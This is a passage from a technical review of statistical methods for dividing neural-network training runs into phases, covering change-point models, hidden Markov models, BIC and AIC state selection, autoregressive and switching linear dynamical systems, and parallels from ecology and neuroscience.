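where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The size of a jump between two checkpoints is the square root of the sum of the squared jumps in all the metrics. If 14 metrics each jump by 0.5 at the same checkpoint, the total jump size is √(14 × 0.25) = 1.87. If they jump at 14 different checkpoints, it is 14 × 0.5 = 7. Shared boundaries are nearly four times cheaper, so the fitted curves tend to change together. Like the sum of squares, this penalty suits dense changes.

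The basic version pulls boundaries towards the middle of the series. In a test with 100 positions and heavy noise, its accuracy at finding changes beyond position 80 fell towards zero as the number of series grew. Bleakley and Vert corrected this by weighting the penalty according to position, and accuracy then rose towards 100% at every position they tried. In practice, they first let the method find too many boundaries, then choose among them using dynamic programming on the summed squared errors.

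The method was designed for genetic data, in which each series is a patient and a study can add more patients. In training, seeds could take the place of patients. A researcher could treat the L2 norms of ten runs as ten series and look for shared boundaries. The weighted method also tolerates changes at slightly different positions in different series, which would be necessary for runs like the 14M *PolyPythias*, whose HMM transitions vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 3.5 checkpoints.

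The group fused lasso favours shared boundaries, and summing cost functions across metrics requires them, so these boundaries are not evidence that the metrics changed at the same time. To test whether the changes coincide, a researcher has to date them separately in each metric.

### Boundaries in one run, states across runs

HMMs and change-point models are closely related. In the decoding example with four checkpoints, the HMM was nine times as likely to stay in a state as to switch. On the scale of squared distances, this is a penalty of 2 × ln 9 ≈ 4.4 per switch. The Viterbi algorithm therefore solves a penalised segmentation problem in which every segment must use one of the existing state means. According to *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021), the update in Bayesian online detection is essentially the forward calculation of an HMM, with the run length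 as the hidden state.

The HMM put a boundary before the last of those four checkpoints. A change-point model with the same penalty of 4.4 finds no boundary, because one segment with its own mean has a loss of 5.4, while the best division into two has a loss of 6.7. The HMM can assign a single checkpoint to the low state because its parameters, which normally come from dozens of other runs, already fix that state's mean. A change-point model has to estimate both means from the run itself, so it needs longer segments or larger shifts.

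In return, a change-point model can describe a run that resembles no other. For the two 410M *PolyPythias* runs that went wrong, it would have fitted a separate mean to the damaged stretch of each, whereas the HMM had to reuse one of its five states.

A change-point model can't produce a training map. On modular addition, the L2 norm of the slowest runs falls, rises and falls again. A change-point model might find three boundaries in such a run and one in a run that takes the direct route. Its output wouldn't show that both runs end in the same state, or that the slow run passed through an optional one. Only a model whose states are shared across all runs can represent forks and detour states. To recover them from change points, a researcher would have to add a second step that groups similar segments from different runs.

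Neither model solves the problem of steady drift, which both divide into steps.

### Change points in training runs

Researchers have mostly applied change-point methods to one training metric at a time. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained OPT, a language model designed by Meta, on 100 million words. They tested its checkpoints on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 classes of sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one that breaks a rule. For each class, they tracked the gap in log perplexity between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Perplexity is high when a model gives a sentence low probability.

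In 24 classes, the ungrammatical sentences had the lower average perplexity both early and late in training. In 34 classes the grammatical ones did. In nine, the advantage switched from the ungrammatical to the grammatical sentences, and none switched the other way. Manna and colleagues suggest that the model at first relies on which words often appear next to each other. For example, "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating", which favours "Patrick is about to talk to" over the correct "Patrick is irritating to talk to". Among the classes they considered fair tests, they judged from the examples that this accounts for 12 of the 14 where the model favoured the ungrammatical sentences and all 30 where it favoured the grammatical ones. They had not yet checked these judgements against an actual word-pair model.

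They dated the separation in each class with two methods, a CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic and a method from ruptures, a software library for change-point detection. The two dates are within a factor of two of each other in only six of the 67 classes. For one class of question constructions, CUSUM gives step 350 and ruptures gives step 9,750. For a class about causative verbs, CUSUM gives step 30,000 and ruptures gives step 8,200.

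Part of this comes from the CUSUM formula, which compares the mean gap before and after each checkpoint but leaves out the factor √(t(n − t)/n). That factor corrects for the greater noise in a mean of few checkpoints, so leaving it out favours boundaries near the ends of the run. Smooth curves can also put the boundary near an end, even without noise. The statistic is always largest at the earliest checkpoint allowed if the gap widens quickly and then levels off, and at the latest if the gap widens ever faster. Of the 67 CUSUM dates, 18 fall on step 350, the second checkpoint saved, and eight fall on step 28,000 or later in a run of 30,800 steps. Many of these dates may reflect the general shape of a curve instead of an abrupt change.

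By contrast, all 67 ruptures dates fall on five checkpoints between steps 3,450 and 9,750. This could reflect a shared transition or a search that considered few positions.

Manna and colleagues chose CUSUM as their main method because its dates differ more clearly between the three groups of classes (p = 0.0006). This is a weak reason because they defined the groups by the sign of the same gap early and late in training. A class whose gap changes sign will tend to have a late shift by construction. They also conclude that a critical period of structure formation culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000. The ruptures dates fit this conclusion, but only two of the 67 CUSUM dates lie in that range. Segmenting all 67 series jointly would have tested for a common transition more directly.

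*The Ignition Index* (2026) applied PELT to a single index of how sharply information becomes available inside a network, measured at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. For the 410M model, PELT found a change at step 256, where the mean of the index rose from 39.6 to 66.0. It found none for the 1.4B model. The checkpoints are mostly spaced at doubling intervals, so nearly half of them come before step 256, which is less than 0.2% of the way through training. With 19 evenly spaced checkpoints, PELT could hardly have detected a change that early.

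*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used two kinds of metrics, grammatical accuracy and the similarity of internal activations between checkpoints, to choose which checkpoints to study. In a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, both change markedly between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The paper identified these transitions from plots, without using a change-point model.

None of these studies fits one set of boundaries to several metrics. Multivariate change-point models of training runs appear to be very rare, although the methods are well established for genomes and house prices. The *PolyPythias* would be an obvious first test case, since their HMM boundaries are available for comparison.

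*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) also tests detectors on separate metrics, in a setting where the correct answer is known. Kakati trained small image networks without labels on synthetic pictures, each generated from three known properties. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, these properties abruptly became harder to recover from the network's output and stayed that way. Kakati ran three standard detectors on each of 11 signals that need no labels, including the training loss. The best combinations of detector and signal, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also gave false alarms in runs without a decline.

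Kakati cautions that other methods might still find the decline in these signals, and a joint detector could succeed if several of them reflected it weakly. But most of the 11 signals kept improving while the networks got worse, and eight of them were better in the declining runs than in the healthy ones at every checkpoint after the onset. A researcher who trusted their agreement would have concluded that training was going well.

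## Choosing the number of states or boundaries

An algorithm can find the best division of a run into a given number of phases, but someone first has to choose that number. Researchers usually fit models with several different numbers of states or boundaries and compare them with a score such as the BIC. These scores work well when the data come from a process like the one the model assumes. But training metrics often drift, and then the scores keep improving as researchers add phases.

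### Likelihood, AIC and BIC

The likelihood L can't settle the number of states by itself, because the likelihood of the data used for fitting always rises as states are added, as a tutorial for hmmlearn, a Python library for HMMs, demonstrates. Two common criteria therefore add a charge for each parameter:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2p

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

Here p is the number of free parameters and n is the number of observations. Lower values are better for both the BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Adding a state lowers a criterion if 2 ln L rises by more than the penalty does. With 154 checkpoints, ln n is 5.04, so the BIC's penalty per parameter is about two and a half times the AIC's.

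*Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) explains that the AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data, while the BIC is used to find the model most likely to be true. Both criteria rely on one of the candidates being true or at least a good approximation. Even then, nobody has fully proved that the BIC finds the right number of states in an HMM as the amount of data grows.

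A third option is held-out likelihood, where a researcher fits the model to some runs and calculates ln L for the others. This needs no penalty for extra parameters, because a state that fits only the quirks of the first runs won't improve the fit to the others. Hu and colleagues used the BIC with eight held-out runs. If they put the held-out likelihood into the BIC formula, as their description suggests, they penalised complexity twice, which favours fewer states.

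The hmmlearn tutorial generates its data from an HMM with four states, and both criteria have a clear minimum at four. Training metrics don't come from an HMM, so this result doesn't carry over to them.

### A straight ramp cut into phases

Suppose a metric rises in a straight line over 154 checkpoints, with very little noise. The trend never changes, so the right number of phases is one. A constant-mean model approximates the rise with a series of steps and treats the remainder as noise.

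If we cut the ramp into K equal segments, each covers 1/K of the rise, so the standard deviation around the segment means is 1/K of its value for the whole ramp. For Gaussian noise, 2 ln L equals a constant minus 2n times the logarithm of this standard deviation. Going from K segments to K + 1 therefore raises 2 ln L by

2n ln((K + 1)/K).

Going from four segments to five improves the fit term of the BIC by 2 × 154 × ln(5/4) = 69. The penalty for one more mean and one more boundary is 2 × ln(154), or about 10, so the BIC is much better with five segments.

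On a ramp, the boundaries fall at equal intervals because a segment's squared error grows with the cube of its length. When the segments are equal, lengthening one adds more error than shortening its neighbour removes. With five segments, the boundaries fall 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through the run, and a plot would show four clear transitions.

Without noise, the BIC keeps falling until there are 31 segments of about five checkpoints each. With noise, it is lowest at fewer segments: 12 if the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the ramp's, and five if it is half the ramp's. Saving ten times as many checkpoints in the noisier case, with equally independent noise, would raise the number from five to nine. The number of phases selected for a drifting metric therefore depends on how noisy the metric is and how often checkpoints are saved.

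Adding seeds doesn't help either. If ten runs follow the same ramp, the fifth segment improves the fit by 687, ten times as much as with one run, while the penalty per parameter rises only from ln 154 = 5.0 to ln 1,540 = 7.3.

### The evenly spaced boundaries at 14M

The boundaries that van der Wal and colleagues report for the 14M *PolyPythias* are nearly evenly spaced and look much like those of a ramp. After an early transition around step 5,000, the remaining four states last 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps on average. Four equal states would have boundaries at steps 39,500, 74,000 and 108,500. The reported means are 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, and each difference is smaller than the spread between seeds.

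An early change followed by steady drift would be enough to produce these boundaries. The agreement between the ten seeds doesn't count against this explanation, because seeds that drift in the same way would also have the same boundaries.

But the resemblance doesn't prove that the later phases are artefacts, because a network could reorganise at roughly even intervals. Also, if van der Wal and colleagues did scale each checkpoint across seeds, the drift would have to be in how the runs differ.

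The 14M models also have the most evenly spaced states of the five sizes. At 160M, the four later states last 16,000, 43,000, 39,000 and 43,000 steps. But uneven spacing isn't evidence of real phases, because a smooth curve that changes speed also produces uneven segments.

### The price of a state

The BIC penalty for adding a state depends on the model's covariance type. hmmlearn offers four types, and with 14 metrics the penalty differs greatly between them.

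| Covariance type | Spread within a state | Means and covariances per state |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | One variance for all metrics | 15 |
| Diagonal | One variance per metric | 28 |
| Full | One variance per metric and one covariance per pair | 119 |
| Tied | One full matrix shared by all states | 14, plus 105 shared |

With a single metric, a state needs only a mean and a variance. Adding a state to a K-state model also adds 2K + 1 starting and transition probabilities, regardless of the number of metrics.

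Hu and colleagues give each state a covariance matrix but don't specify its type. The demonstration in their later software package uses diagonal matrices, but it fits three metrics from four seeds, so it doesn't establish which type they used for the published maps.

A full covariance matrix lets a joint segmentation model discount near-copies of a metric, but with a diagonal one the model counts each copy as new evidence.

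The ramp shows how large the effect is. Suppose all 14 metrics follow the same straight line in ten runs of 154 checkpoints, with independent noise a tenth as large as the ramp's standard deviation. These runs still have no phases. The table gives the approximate number of states that minimizes each criterion.

| HMM fitted to the ramps | Lowest BIC | Lowest AIC |
|---|---|---|
| One metric | 9 states | 12 states |
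| 14 metrics, full covariance | 3 states | 9 states |
| 14 metrics, diagonal covariance | 19 states | 27 states |

With full covariance matrices, the 14 ramps count as one shared movement. Adding a state improves the fit about as much as it would for a single metric, but it adds 119 mean and covariance parameters instead of 2, so the BIC selects three states. With diagonal matrices, adding a state improves the fit 14 times as much and adds only 28 parameters, so the BIC selects 19.

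The AIC and BIC disagree widely in every row, but they agreed in one published result. Elgaar and Amiri tried every number of states from 1 to 20 for their 14M runs, and both criteria were lowest at five. This counts somewhat against pure drift, because it means that the fit improved a great deal up to five states and very little afterwards. The agreement could also be a fault of the fitting. The Baum-Welch algorithm is more likely to miss the best solution when a model has more states, so the improvement could level off even if a better model with six states existed.

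### Six states against fifteen

Hu and colleagues compared their HMM with two simpler models, an HMM fitted to the L2 norm alone and k-means, which assigns each checkpoint to the nearest of several centres and ignores checkpoint order. They used the BIC to choose the number of states or clusters for each model.

| Setting | k-means | HMM, L2 norm only | HMM, 14 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 16 | 15 | 6 |
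| Modular addition, stabilised | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Sparse parities | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| MNIST | 16 | 11 | 6 |

Hu and colleagues prefer the full HMM because having many states dilutes the meaning of each one. That is a fair argument for readability, but the table doesn't show that nine of the L2 norm's 15 states were accidents that adding the other 13 metrics corrected.

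The ramps produce the same pattern even though they contain no phases. One metric gives nine states, while 14 metrics with full covariances give three, only because each state adds more parameters and so carries a larger penalty. With diagonal covariances, the 14 metrics would give more states than the single metric, so the published counts are more consistent with full covariances. This is only weak evidence about which type the code used, since real metrics don't all follow one curve.

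An HMM with fewer states doesn't necessarily have fewer free parameters. For modular addition, the HMM with 15 states and one metric has 254, while the HMM with six states and 14 metrics has 749 if its covariances are full and 203 if they are diagonal.

The k-means result is even less informative because Hu and colleagues allowed at most 16 clusters. The BIC selected this maximum in five of the six settings and might have selected more without the limit. K-means also fits round clusters, so it needs many of them to cover a long, thin trail of checkpoints that a single state with a full covariance matrix could cover.

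The BIC values of the three models don't help, since the models are fit to different data or are of different kinds, and Hu and colleagues warn against comparing them. Comparing the boundaries would be more informative. If the six-state boundaries were a subset of the 15-state ones, the joint model would have kept the strongest changes in the L2 norm and dropped the rest. If they fell elsewhere, the two models would divide training differently. The published comparison gives only the state counts and the BIC values.

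### Checkpoints that repeat each other

The likelihood treats checkpoints within a phase as independent, but training metrics are usually autocorrelated, meaning each value depends on the ones just before it. If the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is ρ and decays geometrically with distance, n checkpoints carry about as much information about a mean as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run carry about as much information about a mean as eight independent ones.

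Replacing 154 with 8 in ln n would make the BIC worse, because it would lower the penalty per parameter from 5.0 to 2.1. The overcounting is in the likelihood, which adds up 154 contributions as though each were new information.

If a metric fluctuates around a constant mean and its checkpoints are independent, placing a boundary at the midpoint raises 2 ln L by about 1 on average, far below the BIC penalty of 10. If successive checkpoints are correlated with ρ = 0.9, the means of the two halves differ much more by chance, and the average increase is about 15, which exceeds the penalty. Choosing the best boundary position instead of the midpoint raises the average increase further.

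### Too many states for a muskox

Ecologists use HMMs to infer an animal's behaviour from its movements. Years before anyone fitted HMMs to neural networks, they found that the AIC and BIC often select more states than they can interpret. To find out why, Pohle and colleagues simulated data from processes with exactly two states.

In the basic version, each state produces step lengths from its own distribution, and the animal has a 10% chance of changing state at each time point. Pohle and colleagues added one complication at a time. They generated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations for each version and fitted ordinary HMMs with two to five states. The table shows how often each criterion chose the correct number of states, two.

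| What the fitted HMM leaves out | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Autocorrelation within each state | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| A typical length of stay above one time point | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A daily rhythm in the chance of switching | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Differences between individuals | 3% | 79% | 96% |
| Outliers in 0.5% of the data | 0% | 30% | 58% |

With autocorrelation, the BIC chose three states in 95% of data sets, and the AIC chose five, the maximum, in 72%. The extra states improved the fit by capturing structure that the model could not otherwise represent. Training runs have nearly all of these complications. Their metrics are autocorrelated, seeds differ, loss spikes produce outliers, and phases usually last longer than one checkpoint.

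The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) replaces L in the BIC formula with the joint likelihood of the data and the decoded state sequence. This favours models whose states overlap little, so it worked well in most of these simulations. In another simulation, with three true but overlapping states, the ICL selected only two in 64% of data sets, while the BIC selected three in 98%. The ICL also does little to prevent drift from being split into extra states, because the segments of a clean ramp hardly overlap.

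Pohle and colleagues found the same difficulty in real data, 25,103 hourly positions from a female muskox in Greenland. With three states, the model plausibly separated resting, foraging and travelling. With five, two of the states described an animal that hardly moved, with average steps of 3.4 and 10.8 metres per hour, although the GPS collar had an error of about 10 metres. AIC and BIC were still better with five states than with three or four, and kept improving up to nine, the most that Pohle and colleagues tried.

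The muskox study settled on three or four states because biologists already know roughly how muskoxen spend their days. Researchers who study training rarely have such knowledge, except for small tasks like modular addition.

An HMM with too many states can still be useful. Pohle and colleagues point out that extra states do no harm if the aim is to forecast the next observations. A six-state HMM may also summarise the weight metrics of a network trained on modular addition very well, even if the network didn't go through six phases.

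### What can limit the number of phases

A direct correction for autocorrelation is to multiply the BIC penalty by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring errors. Autocorrelation exaggerates the evidence about a mean by this factor. After we cut the noiseless ramp into five segments, ρ is still about 0.85. The factor is then about 12, which raises the penalty for the fifth segment from 10 to about 120, well above the improvement of 69.

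Researchers have to estimate ρ, the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints, from the residuals of the larger model, which includes the extra boundary. Without that boundary, a single real jump also makes neighbouring checkpoints look strongly correlated. An estimate of ρ made without it could raise the penalty for adding a boundary so much that the model misses the jump.

Holding out whole runs is better than holding out scattered checkpoints, which are almost identical to their neighbours in the fitted data. A state that describes only one odd seed then doesn't improve the fit to held-out runs from other seeds. But holding out runs doesn't protect against drift that all seeds share, because a five-segment model also fits a held-out run on the same ramp better than a four-segment model does. In simulations that Pohle and colleagues cite, cross-validation, which repeats the procedure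 with different parts held out, was no better than the BIC at finding a suitable number of states.

A sticky prior in a Bayesian HMM gives extra probability to staying in the current state, so the model changes state only on stronger evidence. This removes brief flickers between states, but it helps much less with a ramp, where each state lasts a long time anyway. Staying would have to be about 10¹⁵ times as probable as switching to cancel an improvement of 69. Pohle and colleagues are also sceptical of priors that force the number of states down, because the result then depends on the choice of prior instead of the choice of number.

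Their own procedure still requires some judgement. They recommend fixing a plausible range of state counts beforehand, inspecting every fitted model, checking its errors, and using the AIC and BIC only as guidance. If several models remain reasonable, researchers should report them all. The errors are especially useful for training metrics because they can show when a state is just a slice of a ramp. The metrics then start on one side of the state's mean and end on the other, and the same slope reappears in the next state. A model with [slopes within its phases](#) would describe such a run with fewer pieces.

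Showing results for several state counts also provides a simple test of the boundaries. If a metric jumps at three points, a model with five segments should keep those three boundaries and add a fourth. If the metric instead changes at a constant rate, all three boundaries move, from 25%, 50% and 75% of the run with four segments to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% with five.

Hu and colleagues, van der Wal and colleagues, and Elgaar and Amiri each present their training maps for only one number of states. Refitting the 14M *PolyPythias* with four and six states would show whether the boundaries near steps 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000 move. Refitting the modular addition runs with five, seven and eight states would also be useful for checking the forks in their map. If the four slowest runs still entered a state of their own, their detour would not depend on using six states.

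## Models that allow gradual change within a phase

A model that assumes each metric has a constant mean within a phase can split a steady rise into several phases. Letting metrics change within a phase reduces this problem. Some models fit a straight line to each phase, and others fit a rule that predicts each checkpoint from the one before. All of them keep some smooth trajectories in a single phase that a constant-mean model would divide, but they still divide others.

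### Segments with a slope

Piecewise-linear segmentation fits a line to each segment. In segment k, a metric at checkpoint t follows

zₜ = αₖ + βₖt + noise,

where αₖ sets the height of the line and βₖ its slope. If the lines have to meet at the boundaries, the metric can bend there but not jump. If they don't, it can do either.

When segments can have slopes, a straight ramp is a single segment. Curves are still divided, but into fewer segments. Suppose a metric starts flat and follows a parabola upwards over 154 checkpoints, with independent noise whose standard deviation is a tenth of the curve's. The BIC selects about 12 segments if each has a constant mean, but three if each can have a slope.

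With 14 metrics, each new segment needs 14 heights, 14 slopes and a boundary, or 29 numbers, compared with 15 for constant means. Requiring the lines to meet brings the number back to 15, because each new height then follows from the previous line. But it complicates the search, because the dynamic programming behind PELT needs to compute each segment's cost separately, and when the lines have to meet, that cost depends on the heights at which the previous lines ended.

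### States that remember the previous checkpoint

An autoregressive HMM (AR-HMM) keeps the latent states and transition probabilities of an ordinary HMM but replaces each state's mean with a rule for the next checkpoint:

zₜ = Aₖzₜ₋₁ + bₖ + noise.

Here zₜ is the list of all metrics, Aₖ is a matrix and bₖ is a list of constants. With one metric, Aₖ is a single number. If it is 1, the metric drifts by bₖ per checkpoint, which gives a ramp. If it is between 0 and 1, the metric settles exponentially towards a fixed level. For example, under the rule zₜ = 0.9zₜ₋₁ + 4, a weight norm that starts at 60 falls to 58, 56.2 and then 54.6, closing a tenth of the remaining gap to 40 at each checkpoint. Weight decay tends to produce such curves. An AR-HMM can fit this curve with a single state, whereas a constant-mean HMM would divide it into several.

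The rule also accounts for autocorrelation within a state, which can otherwise lead the BIC to choose too many states. But the rule can hide a real jump if Aₖ is close to 1, because the model then predicts the next value well from the current one at almost any level. A sudden, lasting jump produces only one badly predicted checkpoint, after which the old state fits again.

An AR-HMM also has more parameters. With 14 metrics, Aₖ has 196 entries, bₖ has 14 and the noise covariance has 105, so each state has 315 parameters instead of 119. The autoregressive rule, like the transition matrix, applies once per checkpoint regardless of spacing, so the early *PolyPythias* checkpoints would need separate treatment.

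### One hidden movement behind many metrics

A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) applies the same kind of rule to a short list of hidden continuous variables, x, and treats the metrics as readings of them. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, write it as two equations:

xₜ = Aₖxₜ₋₁ + bₖ + noise

zₜ = Cxₜ + d + noise

In their experiments, all states share C and d, so a change of state affects how x moves but not how x relates to the metrics. An AR-HMM is the special case in which the metrics are x itself.

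This would be a natural way to handle training metrics that nearly duplicate one another. If weight decay moves 14 metrics together, a single hidden variable can represent the shared movement. With two hidden variables, each state needs only nine numbers of its own. The table compares the models, leaving out transition probabilities.

| Model | What can stay in one phase | Numbers per extra phase, 14 metrics |
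|---|---|---|
| HMM with constant means, full covariance | Scatter around a fixed level | 119 |
| Piecewise-linear segments | A straight ramp | 29 |
| AR-HMM, full matrices | Ramps, exponential curves, damped oscillations | 315 |
| SLDS with two hidden variables | The same, if two variables can account for all metrics | 9 |

These differences also affect how many phases the BIC selects. For a single run of 154 checkpoints, the penalty for these parameters is about 1,590 per state for the AR-HMM and 45 for the SLDS. The BIC could therefore reject real phases with the AR-HMM and accept spurious ones with the SLDS.

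On the slowest route in modular addition, the L2 norm falls, rises and falls again, and each swing is about 72% as large as the one before, as in a damped oscillation. These swings are only three differences between state means, which is too few to establish a pattern, but an SLDS might cover this whole detour with one state.

### Switches that depend on position

In a standard SLDS, each state has a constant chance of ending, wherever x happens to be. In the recurrent version (rSLDS), the chance depends on x. With two states, the simplest form is

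probability that the next state is state 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rxₜ + r))),

where R and r are parameters. The formula divides the space of x with a straight boundary, and state 1 becomes likely on one side of it. In training, such a rule could represent a phase that begins once the weight norm has fallen far enough. It could also show whether runs that enter a detour state were already in a different position beforehand.

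Linderman and colleagues compared the standard SLDS with the rSLDS on 10,000 time steps of simulated data in which a point circles an oval track under four different rules. Both models can recover the four states. When the researchers generated new data from the fitted models, the rSLDS reproduced the regular laps, but the standard SLDS switched states at random times and produced paths unlike the original. Recovering a plausible sequence of states is therefore a weaker test of a model than generating realistic data from it.

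### Telling a jump from a steep rise

To compare a jump with a continuous rise, we can fit a curve that includes both. A sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1 around a midpoint m is

zₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − m)/s)).

A logistic step with scale parameter s takes about 4.4s checkpoints to go from 10% to 90% of its height. As s approaches zero, the step becomes a jump, so the jump model doesn't need s and has one parameter fewer.

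If a rise lasts two checkpoint intervals and its midpoint is halfway between two checkpoints, the four values around the midpoint are 0.04, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.96, where a jump would give 0, 0, 1 and 1. The squared differences add up to only 0.13, nearly all of it from the two checkpoints closest to the midpoint. For a rise that lasts 20 intervals, the squared differences add up to 1.76.

Whether we can tell the curves apart depends on the noise. The table gives the chance that the wrong curve fits better, assuming independent noise and known levels, width and midpoint. Estimating these from the data would usually make errors more common.

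| Noise (standard deviation, as a share of the rise) | Rise over 2 intervals | Rise over 20 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 19% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 5% |

The number of measurement intervals a change spans depends on how often the metric is measured. Van der Wal and colleagues have weight metrics every 1,000 steps but benchmark scores only every 10,000. A change that takes 20,000 steps spans 20 intervals of the weight metrics and two of the benchmark scores, so it could look like a ramp in the weights and a jump in the scores. If a change takes 200 steps and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, four times out of five no checkpoint falls within the change, and no statistical method can recover its shape.

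A single jump fits the 20-interval rise poorly, but a constant-mean model can improve the fit by adding boundaries. With noise of 0.1, the BIC selects four or five levels instead of two. A fair comparison must therefore test the sigmoid against a model with several jumps as well as one with a single jump.

Researchers with several seeds can score both models on held-out runs. Each run has its own midpoint, so the score for a held-out run should average its likelihood over the midpoints that are plausible given the other runs. Averaging the metrics across runs first would make abrupt changes look gradual. For one transition in the 14M *PolyPythias*, the timing varies across runs with a standard deviation of 3.5 checkpoints. With that much variation, the average over many runs would rise gradually over about nine checkpoints even if every run jumped within one interval.

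The last step is to simulate runs from each fitted model, with the real checkpoints and realistic noise, and fit both models to the simulated runs. If the jump model often fits simulated gradual rises better, then a better fit to the real data is weak evidence for jumps. This check can still fail if the simulations lack some feature of the real data, as a long dispute in neuroscience shows.

### Do neurons step or ramp?

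In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the parietal cortex, the firing rates of many neurons, averaged over many trials, gradually rise or fall while a monkey decides which way a cloud of dots is moving. Neuroscientists had usually interpreted this ramp as the accumulation of evidence, but a neuron whose rate jumps once per trial, at varying times, would produce the same average.

*Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2015) therefore fitted two models to single-trial spike trains from 40 such neurons. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows a random walk with a steady drift and stays constant if it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate starts at an undecided level and jumps up or down at a random time. The paper compared the models using the deviance information criterion (DIC),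 a score similar to the BIC.

The stepping model did better for 31 of the 40 neurons. If we count only differences above 10, a common threshold for strong support, it did better for 25 neurons and worse for 6. It also reproduced how response variance changed over time much better, with an R² of 0.40 against −0.49 for the other model.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, argued that the comparison favored the stepping model. The trials lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but they estimated that the monkey used only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of evidence. A short ramp could start at any point in the trial, but the ramping model allowed only a fixed start, while the stepping model could place its jump at any time. They also cited experiments that presented evidence as a sequence of shapes, in which LIP neurons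 changed their firing rate by graded amounts with each new shape, which a single jump cannot explain.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found another problem with the ramping model, which had an upper bound but no lower one. A falling rate therefore had to continue towards zero, but the firing rates of real neurons often level off at around 10 spikes per second. Every spike on that plateau counted as evidence against ramping.

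Simulated ramps demonstrated the effect. When the original ramping model generated the data, the comparison correctly identified ramping in all but one case. Adding a constant 10 spikes per second to the same kind of ramps made the comparison strongly favour stepping. The original validation had succeeded because its simulated neurons never fell to a plateau above zero.

The recorded neurons showed the same bias. Ramping won for five of the nine neurons whose lower rate was below 2 spikes per second, but for only four of the other 31. Zylberberg and Shadlen also reanalysed 16 neurons from another experiment, where stepping had won for 12 and ramping for four. After they randomly removed enough spikes to lower the plateau, each model won for eight.

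In 2017, Latimer, Huk and Pillow, in *No cause for pause*, fitted a ramping model with a baseline and found that it was better for about half the neurons, while the stepping model was better for the rest. They still defended the original conclusion, because the stepping model described the data better than the original ramping model even when they used only the early part of each trial, and because many of the neurons whose better model changed did not show classic ramps in their average activity.

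Zoltowski et al. (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, changed the models again. When both models described spike randomness more flexibly, stepping fit better more often. With a baseline and a curved relation between the hidden variable and the firing rate, ramping accounted for about as many neurons as stepping. But for many neurons, the fitted ramp contained so much random movement that it hardly differed from a jump.

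The split between stepping and ramping in the same recordings thus changed from about three to one in favor of stepping to roughly even, mainly because the ramping model now included a baseline. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, a study of dopamine signals in a different task, also classified about half of single trials as steps and half as ramps, but argued for ramps based on other evidence.

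The same mistake can happen with training metrics. A weight norm often falls and then levels off, so a model comparison may favor a jump over a straight line that can't level off, even if the fall was gradual. The sigmoid avoids both problems of the original ramping model because its start is not fixed and it has a plateau at each end. However, it assumes a symmetric rise, so it would fit less well if a metric rose quickly and settled slowly.

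### When switching adds little

An SLDS with one discrete state is an ordinary linear dynamical system, so it can serve as a baseline for judging whether switching is useful. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, using recordings from two paralysed people who moved a cursor through electrodes implanted in the motor cortex. They fitted models with 1 to 16 discrete states and tested each on held-out data.

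The two-state rSLDS decoded the direction to the target and forecast the next observation about as well as the one-state model. It did better on one other measure, the share of each update to the hidden variables that comes from the model's own dynamics rather than from correction by new data. With three or more states, the state assignments became sporadic and followed no stable course across trials.

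Yin and colleagues nevertheless chose two states, partly because the model switched between them consistently across trials. The switch also matched a change they had measured without the model. The speed at which neural activity changed rose sharply at the start of a movement and then dropped by about 93%, although the movement continued. This measurement supports two phases better than the forecasts do, since the forecasts were nearly as good without switching.

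Good predictions don't guarantee correct states either. In *Inferring Multi-Timescale Neural Dynamics with Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, Gong, Zhang and Saxena (2026) simulated 128 channels of spikes from a system that switched between two known regimes, then fitted an SLDS with two different methods. In one example, both methods recovered the hidden variables of held-out trials equally well, with an R² of 0.82. But one identified the regime with a balanced accuracy of 0.95 and the other with 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. A researcher with real training runs would see only the predictions and could not tell which segmentation to trust.

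A switching model may also be the wrong way to describe a set of seeds. Gong and Saxena (2025) note in *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems via Hybrid Tensor-EM Method* that switching models tend to produce solutions with frequent switches. They instead assign each whole trajectory to one of several linear systems. For modular addition, this approach could describe slow and fast seeds as two kinds of run, without dividing either into phases.

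### Two states from one smooth rule

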